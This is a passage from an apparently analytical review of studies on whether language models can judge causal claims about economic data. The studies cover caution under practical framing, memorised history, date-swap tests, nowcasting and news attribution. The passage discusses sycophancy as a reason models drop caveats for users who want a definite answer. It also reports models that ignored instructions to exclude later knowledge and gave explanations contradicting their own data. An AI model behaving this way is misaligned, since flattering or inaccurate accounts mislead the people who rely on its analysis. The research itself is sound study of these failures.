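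Among the largest models in each family, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted 36% of the 718 non-explanations and Gemma 3 27B accepted 64%. Both were much better at rejecting pairs that contained a false statement. A model used to check commentary could therefore reject an invented stimulus and still accept an unsupported link between a real stimulus and a real fall in unemployment.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models become too willing to accept explanations as they get larger. The smallest Llama model accepted only 12% of genuine explanations, while the largest accepted 85%. But the smallest model answered "no" to nearly everything, which exaggerates the trend. The share of non-explanations rejected fell only from 68% for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 64% for the one with 70 billion. The smallest and largest Gemma models rejected equal shares.

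To find out what misled the models, the researchers measured how similar in meaning the two statements in each pair were. For Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was 0.580 for non-explanations that it wrongly accepted and 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. This difference is small, about 0.4 standard deviations, and doesn't prove that similarity caused the mistakes. Genuine explanations were also more similar to their assertions than non-explanations were, by about 0.03 on average, so similarity is a weak but valid clue. To show that similarity misleads models, a researcher would have to reword the same pair to share more or fewer words and see whether the verdict changed.

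Economics was the models' best subject in this test, but it accounted for only 100 questions, all from the two lowest grades tested. Unlike the causes of a rise in unemployment, the answers to textbook questions are agreed, and a model may have learned them in training. In commentary, "recession", "stimulus" and "unemployment" often appear together, so a sentence that links them could seem like a good explanation even if no evidence supports it.

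### Research questions and management requests

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied whether the purpose of a request changes a model's caution about causal claims. The experiment used six scenarios about companies that adopt AI, such as a consulting firm where reports took 40% less time to write after adopting it. In every scenario the evidence was too weak to show that AI caused the change. Each of four models answered an academic and a practical version of each scenario ten times, which gave 480 answers.

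A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as showing causal caution if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as a confounder or reverse causation. In a second round, Okumura asked the practical questions again and followed each answer with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious academic answers | Cautious practical answers | Incautious answers that became cautious on request |
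|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 45 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 49 of 50 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 52 of 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 40 of 56 |

Models stayed cautious in 91.7–100% of answers to the academic prompts but only 6.7–18.3% of answers to the practical ones. Okumura attributes the difference to the framing and says the two versions have identical statistical content. But five of the six practical prompts, as printed, leave out the data altogether, so they give the model no correlation to warn about. In one, a supervisor has ordered the department to adopt AI, and the user asks how to draw up a plan. In the academic version, a think tank produced 30% more reports after adopting AI, and the user asks whether this shows an improvement in productivity.

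The models were cautious in 34 of 40 answers to the consulting firm scenario, the only practical scenario that repeats its figure, and in one of 200 answers to the other five. After seeing the results, Okumura grouped the prompts by type of request. In the consulting prompt, the user asks how to judge whether to adopt AI, while in the others the user asks for a plan or a persuasive argument. The type of request could explain the difference in caution, but so could the missing data. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because only one scenario asks how to judge.

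The academic prompts also encourage caution more openly than a typical research question would. They instruct the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and then ask whether the data show an effect. The experiment therefore compares models given data and a causal question with models mostly given neither. Its results on practical requests are still useful, because someone who asks how to persuade a board that AI speeds up decisions would benefit from hearing that this is uncertain, and the models almost never mentioned it.

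The scoring and statistics also have weaknesses. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four models under test. Okumura, who designed the scoring rules and was the only human rater, checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for practical answers by Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody checked the scores for academic answers, other models, or answers after reconsideration. Each prompt ran ten times, so the 60 answers in each group cover only six different questions, which makes the very strong statistical results look more certain than they are.

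After the request to reconsider, 186 of the 207 incautious answers across the four models (about 90%) became cautious. But the request mentions causal relationships, which is a strong hint about what was missing. A plain "Please reconsider" would have shown how much the hint mattered. The scoring also doesn't record whether the advice changed, so an answer could count as cautious if it added that other factors may have played a role but kept the same recommendation.

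None of the six scenarios contained good evidence for a causal claim, so a model that doubted every causal claim would have earned a perfect score. If the commentary on the invented unemployment table had cited a neighbouring country with the same export slump but no tax reform, a request to reconsider might have led the model to withdraw a conclusion that the comparison supported. Okumura did not test for such over-correction, and suggests giving the causal check to a separate model.

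Mai and colleagues used a longer reminder and put it before the stories. It told the model to outline alternative explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty. The average rating of the link between events fell from 5.94 to 4.90 for a small Llama model, from 5.12 to 3.80 for Gemma and from 4.14 to 3.44 for DeepSeek. With the reminder, Gemma and DeepSeek were both below the human average of 4.34. The researchers didn't try the reminder on the version of the stories with direct proof, so the results don't show whether the models became better judges or simply lowered all their ratings.

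### Inability or helpfulness

These failures have two main explanations. Models may be unable to distinguish evidence that supports a causal claim from evidence that doesn't, or they may be able to but omit caveats when a user seems to want a definite answer.

Okumura favours the second explanation and connects it with sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they expect or want to hear. The paper summarises work by Sharma and co-authors (2024), who found sycophancy in several leading models and traced it partly to the human ratings used in training, since people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations. That research mostly concerned factual accuracy, but Okumura argues that the same pressure also affects how far a model goes beyond its evidence. If a manager asks for an argument to present to the board, caveats make the answer seem less helpful.

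The models' answers when asked to reconsider fit this account. They named confounders and reverse causation although the request did not explain either idea, so they already knew about them. The jump in "random" answers to the number puzzles also supports this account, because one extra sentence could not have taught a model to recognise randomness.

However, sycophancy is not needed to explain either result. A model may simply follow the request, giving a rule when the prompt asks for a rule and a plan when it asks for a plan. To test for sycophancy, researchers would have to keep the data and the task the same and change only what the user appears to believe. They could also compare a model before and after training on human ratings. Okumura did neither, and acknowledges that the study observed only the models' output.

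There is also evidence that models can't reliably recognize false patterns and explanations. The school questions asked for a plain yes or no and included no fictional manager hoping for good news, but the models still accepted many false explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept finding patterns in random numbers even after the prompt allowed it to report none. These tests require a model to judge a particular case, while a model can get a cautious score from Okumura just by naming a plausible problem. A model could know every standard objection to causal claims and still be unable to tell which ones apply to a given table.

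Mai and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in the internal activity of three small models. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break down this activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. When the prompt included the reminder, features associated with analysis became more active and features associated with details of the story became less active. The researchers describe one of these groups as features that track "analysis-oriented instructions", which is what the reminder consists of, so the features may have responded to its wording whether or not the models reasoned more carefully. A control reminder of similar length had less effect, but it also lacked the analytical vocabulary, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

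A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers removed the reminder and directly changed the ten features it had affected most. The Llama model's average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48, so these features influence the answer. However, changing ten randomly chosen features lowered the rating to 5.31, more than 40% of that drop, and pushing the original ten in the opposite direction hardly changed it. Some of the drop may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. The experiment also can't show whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because it used only the ambiguous stories.

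The wording of the request clearly affects how often models express doubt, but it remains uncertain how well they can judge a specific causal claim. It is therefore risky for a tool that comments on economic tables to rely on a standing instruction to be cautious. The model might add "other factors may have contributed" to every paragraph, so readers would see the same warning whether a paragraph rests on a comparison with a neighbouring country or on three averages.

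## Tests of whether models read the figures or recall history

When a commentary names a cause, the model may have inferred it from the figures or recalled it from the history it learned in training. Suppose the statistician labels the invented unemployment table "United States" and dates quarter 13 to the start of 2008. A model will probably write about the housing crash and the failure of Lehman Brothers. If the statistician keeps the same figures but dates quarter 13 to the start of 2020, the model will probably write about the pandemic.

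A model could recognise a familiar episode from the shape of the data alone, without a heading, date or country name. For example, US unemployment averaged under 4% in one quarter of 2020 and about 13% in the next, and no other stretch of the modern record looks like that.

A cause recalled in this way may well be true. But the model might have written the same text if the statistician had pasted in another country's figures by mistake, so readers would be wrong to take the text as an analysis of the table.

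### What models remember about economic data

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested how much economic data a model holds in memory. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, for the quarterly values of four US series since the 1940s. The model had no web search, and they averaged ten answers for each quarter. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points, with growth in output and industrial production at annual rates:

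| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The errors shrink over time partly because the economy became less volatile, which makes any estimate more accurate. Even so, an error of 0.07 points is far smaller than the 2.1-point rise in the invented table. A model with recall this accurate could correctly describe a decade of US unemployment without being given any data.

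For GDP and industrial production, the model followed the general course of booms and slumps but missed many quarterly swings. This is a problem for commentary because the model's recall is good enough to identify an episode, but may not be precise enough to detect that a figure in the prompt differs from what happened.

Models also blend different versions of the same figure when they recall it. Crane and colleagues asked for the first and the revised GDP figures separately, then calculated which mixture of the two published figures best matched each answer. The best match was 59% revised and 41% first release when they asked for the revised figure, and 66% first release and 34% revised when they asked for the first release. If a model that blended figures in these proportions had learned both figures for US growth in the second quarter of 2022, −0.9% at first release and +0.3% after revision,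 it would answer about −0.2% when asked for the revised one. It might then explain a fall that the current data no longer show.

There are also signs that later quarters affect what the model recalls about earlier ones. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore all data after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter's growth. A simple comparison showed no link. After they controlled for current, past and expected growth, a one-point surprise was associated with a rise of about 0.16 points in the model's figure for the quarter before, in data since 1990 excluding 2020. They call this evidence preliminary, and the link disappears when they analyse all the years since 1960 together.

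Commentary may also have to account for what people knew at the time. "The central bank cut rates because unemployment had risen in December" is false if the December figure came out after the decision. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked the model for the latest month of data available on 13 monthly indicators. They counted an indicator as wrong on a given day if more than half of ten answers cited data that the agency had not yet released. No indicator was wrong on more than 7% of days, but on 20.2% of days at least one was wrong. Telling the model to be less conservative made it more accurate about construction spending and less accurate about consumer prices.

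The model's memory was weaker for recent events. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended in April 2024. Testing a commentary tool on the 2008 crisis therefore tests it on a period the model recalls well, although users will mostly ask about last quarter.

### Why instructions and masking may fail

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), who asked a model for specific historical values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced values from before the end of its training data almost exactly. Developers could mask the data by removing names and dates, or tell the model to respect a historical boundary, but neither prevented this recall in the study. Crane and colleagues found less accurate recall and suggest that the results depend on the model and the prompt.

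Masking probably fails partly because a model can identify the period from the numbers alone. Suppose unemployment, rounded to one decimal place, starts at one of 60 possible levels and then moves up or down by at most 0.3 points each quarter. That gives seven possible changes per quarter, so eight quarters allow 60 × 7^7, or about 49 million, different sequences. US data since 1948 contain only about 300 stretches of eight quarters, so almost every stretch is unique.

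A summary table is harder to recognise than a full series because it leaves out the order of the values. It can still be identifiable, since three means with 60 possible values each allow 216,000 combinations, and the spreads and trends narrow the search further. A developer can check whether a model recognises a masked table by asking it to guess the country and the years.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes measuring the effect of memory instead of trying to remove it. To estimate how likely a model is to have memorized an outcome, researchers ask it whether a past figure went up or down. They then test whether the model's forecasts are more informative where memorization is more likely. A similar comparison could work for commentary. If a model names specific events mostly for periods it has memorized well, the events probably come from memory.

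### The same figures under a different date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia tested three openly available models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave each model the US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead with an explanation. One version of each prompt used the true date, and the other presented the same figures as being from February 2030, long after the models' release.

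In both versions, the researchers told the model not to use knowledge from after a cutoff date. The cutoff was three years before the true date in the first test and on the true date in the second. A model that followed this instruction and relied on the figures should give the same spread of forecasts for both dates. The researchers collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025.

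All three models failed both tests. In the first, the probability of such large differences arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000 for every model and variable, even after a correction for testing 80 dates. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic.

The models' explanations are more relevant to commentary than their forecasts. For November 2008, the prompt listed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of the answers. Under the true date, the answers mostly described these figures as the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, the answers described rising inflation as the greater risk.

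Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned financial stress and recent rate cuts, although the prompt ruled out knowledge from after November 2005. DeepSeek's explanations often used only the figures, with the plausible argument that such a low interest rate made recession a bigger danger than inflation. With the same low rate in 2030, however, DeepSeek's explanations reached the opposite conclusion. An explanation can therefore depend on recalled history without mentioning any historical event, so an editor could not detect the problem by searching the text for outside facts.

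In at least one case, a model cited events from after its forecast date. The prompt set the date at 15 August 2008 and prohibited using later knowledge, but Qwen3 justified its inflation forecast with the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

A different date could change a forecast for reasons other than memory. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff to August 2025 and compared forecasts for later dates up to 2035, whose outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. These forecasts mostly differed from one another much less than the forecasts for the true and fake dates did. The exceptions, such as Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the month, were too few to explain the overall result. The models may also have wrongly treated the date of the forecast as the cutoff in the first test, but that can't explain the result of the second test, in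 which the two dates are the same.

Using the context of 2008 is often appropriate in a commentary, but here the models had instructions to leave it out. The result suggests that a developer can't make a model use only the figures in a table just by instructing it to, although newer models or those that reason at length before answering might do better.

### Changing the figures and keeping the question

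The opposite experiment keeps the question and changes the data. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than chance at working out how a series arose. They also asked models other multiple-choice questions about series, and the models kept much of their accuracy when the series were removed. The wording of the questions and answers evidently contained many clues. On harder questions that compared two series, seeing the data helped most models only a little.

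Researchers have since trained models specifically for time series. Chen, Ni and colleagues reproduced the published results of several of these models in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026). TimeOmni-1 correctly answered 88.5% of its own test questions on scenario understanding, compared with 41.0% for the general model it was built from. On causality questions, the scores were 67.6% and 18.8%. The specialised training clearly improved performance on these tasks, but the scores don't measure progress on the 2024 test, which used different questions.

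Chen and colleagues then gave TimeOmni-1 and three other systems a shared set of questions from other sources, and altered the series in six ways without changing the questions. The table shows accuracy on questions of causal diagnosis for the original data and four of the alterations:

| System | Real series | Same values, shuffled | Random noise | Series from another question | No series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
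| TimeOmni-1 | 33.7% | 31.9% | 33.9% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| ChatTS | 28.4% | 28.9% | 29.1% | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| Time-MQA | 27.2% | 25.6% | 27.3% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 33.4% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 26.6% | 29.6% |

Three of the four systems did at least as well with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real series but none of its movements over time. ChatTS did best without any series, so its answers to these questions apparently gained nothing from the data. TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA lost six to eight points without the series but nothing with noise, which suggests that they used the level and spread of the data but not the order of events, which is needed to check whether a supposed cause came before its effect. However, all the scores are low, so the systems had little skill to lose.

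The systems used the data more in other tasks. TimeOmni-VL detected anomalies with 70.9% accuracy when given the real series, but without the series it called every case normal and scored 45.6%. When altering the data changed the correct answer to a question comparing two series, all four systems gave the new answer more often than the old one.

Removing the data can also change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. ChatTS recognised patterns with 59.9% accuracy when given the series and 59.2% without it. Yet removing the series changed about 30% of its answers, with almost as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A developer who sees a commentary change with the figures therefore can't assume that the model has interpreted them correctly.

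Two of the systems, TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL, also explain their answers. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare these explanations with the data, and found that the data supported about half of the individual claims about the series. Under a stricter standard that judged each explanation as a whole, the data supported the stated premises in only 2.1% of TimeOmni-1's explanations and 11.2% of TimeOmni-VL's. The reasoning steps were valid in 27.3% and 34.3%, respectively. But 92.2% of TimeOmni-VL's explanations agreed with its final answer, so an explanation that fits its conclusion may still misdescribe the data. One explanation correctly gave the sizes of two swings as 14 and 7.29 but described the second as larger.

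These four systems are small by current standards, built on general models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may read data better. Zhou and colleagues asked some larger models, including GPT-4o, to write captions for series supplied as both numbers and a plot. Removing the plot made little difference to the captions of most of the models they examined. They conclude that models rely mainly on expectations about how such series typically behave. But the numbers were still in the prompt, so the models may have read those instead of the plot. When the researchers kept the plot and removed the values printed on it, the models reported maximums, minimums and means less accurately.

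Models can also struggle to find one value in a short list. Zhou and colleagues gave models six values with a starting date and asked which value belonged to a later date. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, answered correctly 46.7% of the time when it read the values as text. This figure exaggerates the difficulty because the researchers had first discarded every question that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly.

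Calculating the statistics in advance avoids some of these problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote accurate captions for 49 of 50 series when Zhou and colleagues supplied the mean, spread and extremes, along with background information such as units and location. When it had the series without this material, only 5 of 50 captions were accurate. The experiment can't separate the effect of the statistics from that of the background information. In another test, a model that wrote a program to calculate the figures reported the mean correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a smaller model from the same family that wrote its captions directly.

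### Forecasting figures before publication

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, a test in which models with web search estimate 16 US indicators before their official release, so the models can't have memorised the figures. Economists call such estimates of the current or latest period nowcasts. Four models made nowcasts every hour for target months from November 2025 to March 2026.

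The researchers compared the models with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. They treated the gap between a model's nowcast and the consensus as the surprise that the model expected. From past data on how share prices respond to such surprises, they predicted the market's move around each release and compared it with the actual move. If S_model is the sum of the squared errors from the model's nowcasts and S_cons is the same sum for the consensus, the score is

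(S_cons − S_model) / (S_cons + S_model)

A positive score means the model did better than the consensus. GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie, with squared errors about 0.8% smaller than those of the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models scored below zero. In a later test in July and August 2026, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents scored +0.020, compared with −0.080 for the same model working alone.

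A model that copied the consensus would also score zero. But GPT-5 and the other models probably weren't copying, because their last nowcast before a release typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 times the usual size of a surprise, and the gap didn't close as the release approached. The models were better on production and housing than on inflation, where they mostly did worse than the professionals.

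This is good evidence that language models can do more than repeat economic history. With access to current sources, they can combine new information into an estimate about as good as the professional consensus. Newer models may do better.

However, an accurate forecast doesn't show that the forecaster knows the cause. In the earlier example of the tax reform and the export slump, a forecaster needs to know only their combined effect to predict unemployment while both continue. Someone who believes the reform caused the whole rise makes the same forecast as someone who believes it prevented a larger one. Their forecasts would differ only if one factor changed without the other, for example if parliament repealed the reform while exports were still weak.

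Nowcasts can also succeed without causal knowledge. New claims for unemployment benefits help predict the unemployment rate because both measure job losses, but the claims don't cause those losses. In their main test, Zhao and colleagues asked only for numbers, so the scores don't measure whether a model can explain why an indicator moved.

They separately examined 7,078 short explanations that GPT-5 gave for its estimates. Official statistical sources made up 62.1% of the model's citations, and 93.4% of the 652 calculations they extracted were correct to within 2%. But in 69.5% of the explanations with both a checked calculation and a forecast, the forecast differed from the calculated value. Some of these differences are reasonable, because the calculation may cover an earlier period than the forecast.

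One explanation they quote contains errors that an arithmetic check can miss. GPT-5 applied 1.3% growth to a GDP of $24,066 billion and correctly calculated about $24,379 billion. But 1.3% was an annual rate, so GDP after one quarter should have been only about $24,144 billion. The model then lowered its estimate "modestly" to $24,050 billion because of weaker momentum. That is below the starting value, so the forecast implies that the economy shrank, but the explanation describes only a slowdown.

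Zhao and colleagues also attribute one of GPT-5's revisions to that day's news. On 8 April 2026, its estimate of annual inflation for March rose from about 2.7% to about 3%. A report that morning showed an unexpectedly large fall in US petrol stocks, and central bank minutes published that afternoon warned of inflation. The researchers credit both and calculate that the petrol report could account for a change of roughly this size. Timing alone can't separate the effects of the two documents. Researchers could test this by rerunning the model on the same day's news with one document withheld, which they couldn't do with an economy.

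### The date-swap test

To find out where the causes in a commentary come from, researchers can give a model the same table under different headings and count which causes change. Suppose the invented table described the United States, with unemployment rising from early 2008. Four versions would be enough for a basic test:

| Version | Heading | Cause that recalled history would suggest |
|---|---|---|
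| True dates | United States, rise from early 2008 | The financial crisis |
| No dates | No country or years | None in particular, unless the model recognises the figures |
| Shifted dates | United States, rise from early 2020 | The pandemic |
| Swapped country | Iceland, rise from early 2008 | The collapse of Iceland's banks |

The researchers would run each version many times, because a model's answers vary, and record how often each cause appears. If 90 of 100 commentaries give the financial crisis as a cause under the true heading and only 5 of 100 do so without dates, the heading accounts for most of those claims. With 100 runs per version, gaps of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. The descriptions of the figures should stay the same, since unemployment rises by 2.1 points in every version.

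If the stated cause changes with the heading, the table was not the evidence for it. The claim may still be true, but the writer needs another source for it. A cause that stays the same may also be poorly supported, because a model may attribute every rise in unemployment to weak demand. The researchers should therefore also keep the true heading and reverse the figures, so that unemployment falls in 2008. If the model still writes that unemployment jumped because of the crisis, it is ignoring the table. The best response would point out that the figures don't match the historical record.

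The same mismatch complicates the shifted version, because a model that can recall the real figures for 2020 may write more cautiously when the table contradicts them. Using a date after the end of the model's training avoids this problem, as Eliseev and Seleznev did in their tests. For the version without dates, the researchers should ask the model afterwards to guess the country and years, and analyse the runs with correct guesses separately.

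Eliseev and Seleznev in effect ran the shifted-date part of this test, but on forecasts with explanations rather than commentary about past data. They compared the numerical forecasts statistically, but read only a sample of the explanations and didn't count the causes in them. Their results make it likely that many causes in a commentary would change with the date, but don't show how many.

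## Systems that name causes for breaks and price moves

A model that recognises a date can name a famous event from that time without analysing any figures, and some software deliberately uses this ability. Lukassen and colleagues' break-detection system runs ten algorithms and has a language model explain each break that enough of them detect. The software can put these explanations next to the charts in a PDF report.

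### Seven famous breaks

The seven series on which Lukassen and colleagues tested the system each come with an event that counts as the cause of the break:

| Series | Frequency | Listed event |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of the Nile | Yearly | Aswan dam, 1898 |
| UK road casualties | Monthly | Seat-belt law, 1983 |
| Passengers at LaGuardia Airport, New York | Monthly | September 11 attacks, 2001 |
| Ireland's public debt relative to GDP | Yearly | Banking crisis, 2009 |
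| Antarctic ozone | Yearly | Peak depletion, 1993 |
| US robocalls | Monthly | Ruling on call restrictions, 2018 |
| Nuclear share of Japan's electricity | Yearly | Fukushima disaster, 2011 |

Three models explained each of the six breaks the system found, and a model judge compared the 18 explanations with the listed events. DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each named the listed event for four breaks, and GPT-4o did so for two, so 10 of the 18 explanations were right. If the one break the system missed counts as a failure for all three models, the system succeeded in 10 of 21 cases, or 48%.

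These scores mostly measure how well a model recalls known events. If a prompt mentions LaGuardia passengers and September 2001, the model can name the cause without any statistics. The 30-day averages in the prompt add little, because the seven series have only one value per month or year. Unless the researchers widened the window, each average came from one or two values.

The other eight explanations may have given a wrong event or none, since the judge had to mark both as incorrect. The list of correct answers also has faults. The dam is a doubtful cause of the Nile break, so a model that named the decline in rainfall would lose a mark. "Peak depletion" describes the low point of the ozone series and doesn't explain it.

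Lukassen and colleagues conclude that combining ten algorithms improves the explanations as well as the detection, because the model is given information about how strongly the algorithms agree. When the software used a single algorithm, only 3 of 9 explanations were right. That algorithm found only three breaks, however, so its score and the ensemble's cover different sets of events, and the additional breaks may have been easier to explain. If both versions were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in favour of the ensemble would still occur about one time in four. A fairer test would have the software explain the same breaks with and without the information about agreement.

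### Explanations for false breaks

The evaluation didn't score what the models wrote about the ensemble's four false breaks. In normal use, the software would explain these breaks like any others. With three models, that would add 12 explanations to the 18 scored. If all 12 named an event as the cause, the share of correct explanations would fall from 10 of 18 to 10 of 30.

Some of the four may be real changes, since the list has only one break per series and air traffic at LaGuardia probably changed more than once in 39 years. Researchers could settle this with a null test by generating series without any break, giving the model an arbitrary date and counting how often it names a cause. The prompt's request for possible external events would encourage the model to name one, despite the prompt's warning against speculation. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026) describes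 a system that reports unusual values in a series. That system's prompt forbids "unsupported causes" and allows it to report that it found nothing unusual.

Two sample explanations from Lukassen and colleagues show how a model can give more weight to the date of a break than to the data. The first concerns an upward shift in the daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on 9 March 2020. Such a shift should mean that share prices were doing better, but the model wrote that it "reflects increased market turbulence" and described a crash. The model also cited the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic, which came two days after the break.

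In the second sample, the model was given documents and told to distinguish correlation from likely causation. It wrote that an upward break on 30 March 2020 "can be causally linked to the Federal Reserve's emergency measures", which the Fed had announced on 15 March. The only evidence it gave was timing. On timing alone, the stimulus package of about $2 trillion that became law on 27 March is a better candidate, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

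The system did avoid an unsupported causal claim in one test. The researchers invented a company whose monthly users rose from 175,000 to more than 210,000 in July 2022 after it launched a recommendation engine. They also wrote 30 irrelevant documents, such as staff policies and IT notices, and a memo announcing the launch. The model gave the launch as the cause when the memo was available, but without the memo it replied that the documents did not explain the change.

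This is the right behaviour, but the test is a single scenario and an easy one, since few people would attribute a surge in users to a holiday policy. A harder version would replace the memo with a document about a small advertising campaign in the same month. It would test whether the model treats a relevant event at the right time as only a possible cause.

### News articles as causes

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, attribute price moves in prediction markets to individual news articles. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, so a contract's price roughly reflects the probability that traders give the event. For each daily move, a language model was given the prices before and after it and up to 30 articles from the preceding three days. The model then divided responsibility for the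 move among the articles and a "null event", which meant that none of the articles explained it.

The share of moves assigned to the null event depended heavily on model size. Given the same prices and articles, the larger of two Qwen models attributed 11.9% of the moves to news and the smaller one 47.8%, about four times as many. Their answers therefore differed on at least 35.9% of the moves, and no independent record shows which model was right.

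Some indirect evidence supports the larger model's attributions. In the two markets studied, it attributed 19% of moves on Kalshi and 10% of moves on Polymarket to news. Large moves later reversed 17% of the time on Kalshi and 42% on Polymarket. Share prices tend to reverse after extreme moves without identified news, so the larger model may have been right to find fewer causes on Polymarket.

Yu and colleagues give one example they consider plausible and one they consider spurious. In the plausible case, the price of a contract on a Japanese interest rate increase rose from 0.69 to 0.84 after an article reported that the central bank would weigh the pros and cons of raising rates. In the spurious case, a contract on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 fell from 0.32 to 0.225 and then recovered. The model attributed 75% of the fall to an article reporting that Ethereum's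 price was flat.

The model often gave the same article as the cause of both rises and falls in other Ethereum contracts. Opposite moves can share a cause, because bad news for Ethereum should lower the price of a bet that it will rise and raise the price of a bet that it will fall. But a report that Ethereum's price is flat is a poor explanation for either move. The model evidently treated the article's shared subject with the contracts as a sign of causation.

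Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions don't establish causes. Their forecasting model correctly predicted the direction of attributed Kalshi moves 89.4% of the time when given the articles chosen in hindsight, compared with 84.5% when given articles that another model chose without access to the outcome. The higher accuracy doesn't validate the attributions either, because the model that chose in hindsight had access to the move, so its choice of a positive or negative article could reveal the direction.

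*Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) describes a system that shows how much a prediction depends on a few articles. It removes the most influential supporting articles one by one until the prediction changes. It displays a warning if removing fewer than five articles changes the prediction, if it found fewer than five in total, or if more than 60% came from one source. An explanation of a price move could carry the same warnings. Readers would then see how little evidence the model used, though a claim that rests on 50 articles can still be wrong about what moved the market.

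### One explanation for 87 events

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, asked six models to map how news events affect financial markets. Each prompt contained a short description of one of 937 events and the previous 63 trading days of data on 20 indicators, including gold, oil and share prices. The model drew arrows from the event to the indicators and from one indicator to another, gave each arrow a direction of effect, and explained the mechanism in a sentence. This task involves working forward from an event, while explaining a change in unemployment involves working backward to a cause, but both require a mechanism that fits the particular case.

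Llama 3.1 8B often used a stock phrase. For 87 different events, it wrote "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand". Zheng and colleagues compared this explanation with what market experts wrote about three of the events:

- In February 2022, Russia announced a partial withdrawal of troops from the Ukrainian border. An analyst attributed weaker demand for gold to the apparent easing of the crisis.
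- In March 2020, the US central bank offered $1.5 trillion in liquidity during a stock market crash. Experts described investors selling gold to raise cash.
- In March 2023, the US Treasury secretary pledged to protect depositors at smaller banks. Morgan Stanley linked this and other support to a recovery in confidence.

In each case, the stock phrase leaves out something that could have reduced the demand for gold. But the comparison covers only three events, which the researchers selected, and one small model from 2024. The expert analyses, published within a week of the news, are also after-the-fact explanations, so they show what the model overlooked but don't prove what moved the price of gold.

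Some explanations contradicted their graphs. When a British politician refused to rule out sanctions against China, Llama 3.1 8B predicted in its explanation that the US dollar would strengthen, but the arrow in its graph marked the effect as negative. Zheng and colleagues print six such contradictions, all from openly available models. A program can find these errors even when the true cause is unknown, because the explanation and the arrow can't both be right.

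To test whether the graphs contained useful information, the researchers had a separate model forecast the indicators with and without them. The table compares the change in its average error with how often each model repeated an explanation word for word:

| Model | Repeated explanations of direct effects | Change in forecast error with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | +4.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.05% | +0.9% |
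| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | +3.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.1% | +3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | +4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.7% | −3.7% |

The graphs from four models made the forecasts worse, and Gemini's made no clear difference. The forecasting model could use a good graph, since its error fell by 13.6% with graphs that the researchers calculated partly from the market's actual response. But no model could match those graphs without hindsight.

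Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose graphs reduced the average error, even though it repeated many of its explanations. The graph it drew for an event worked better than graphs it had drawn for other events, so the arrows contained information specific to each event. Repetitive wording therefore doesn't prove that a graph is bad. The forecasting model received the arrows but not the sentences, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations were good.

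### Explanations for investors

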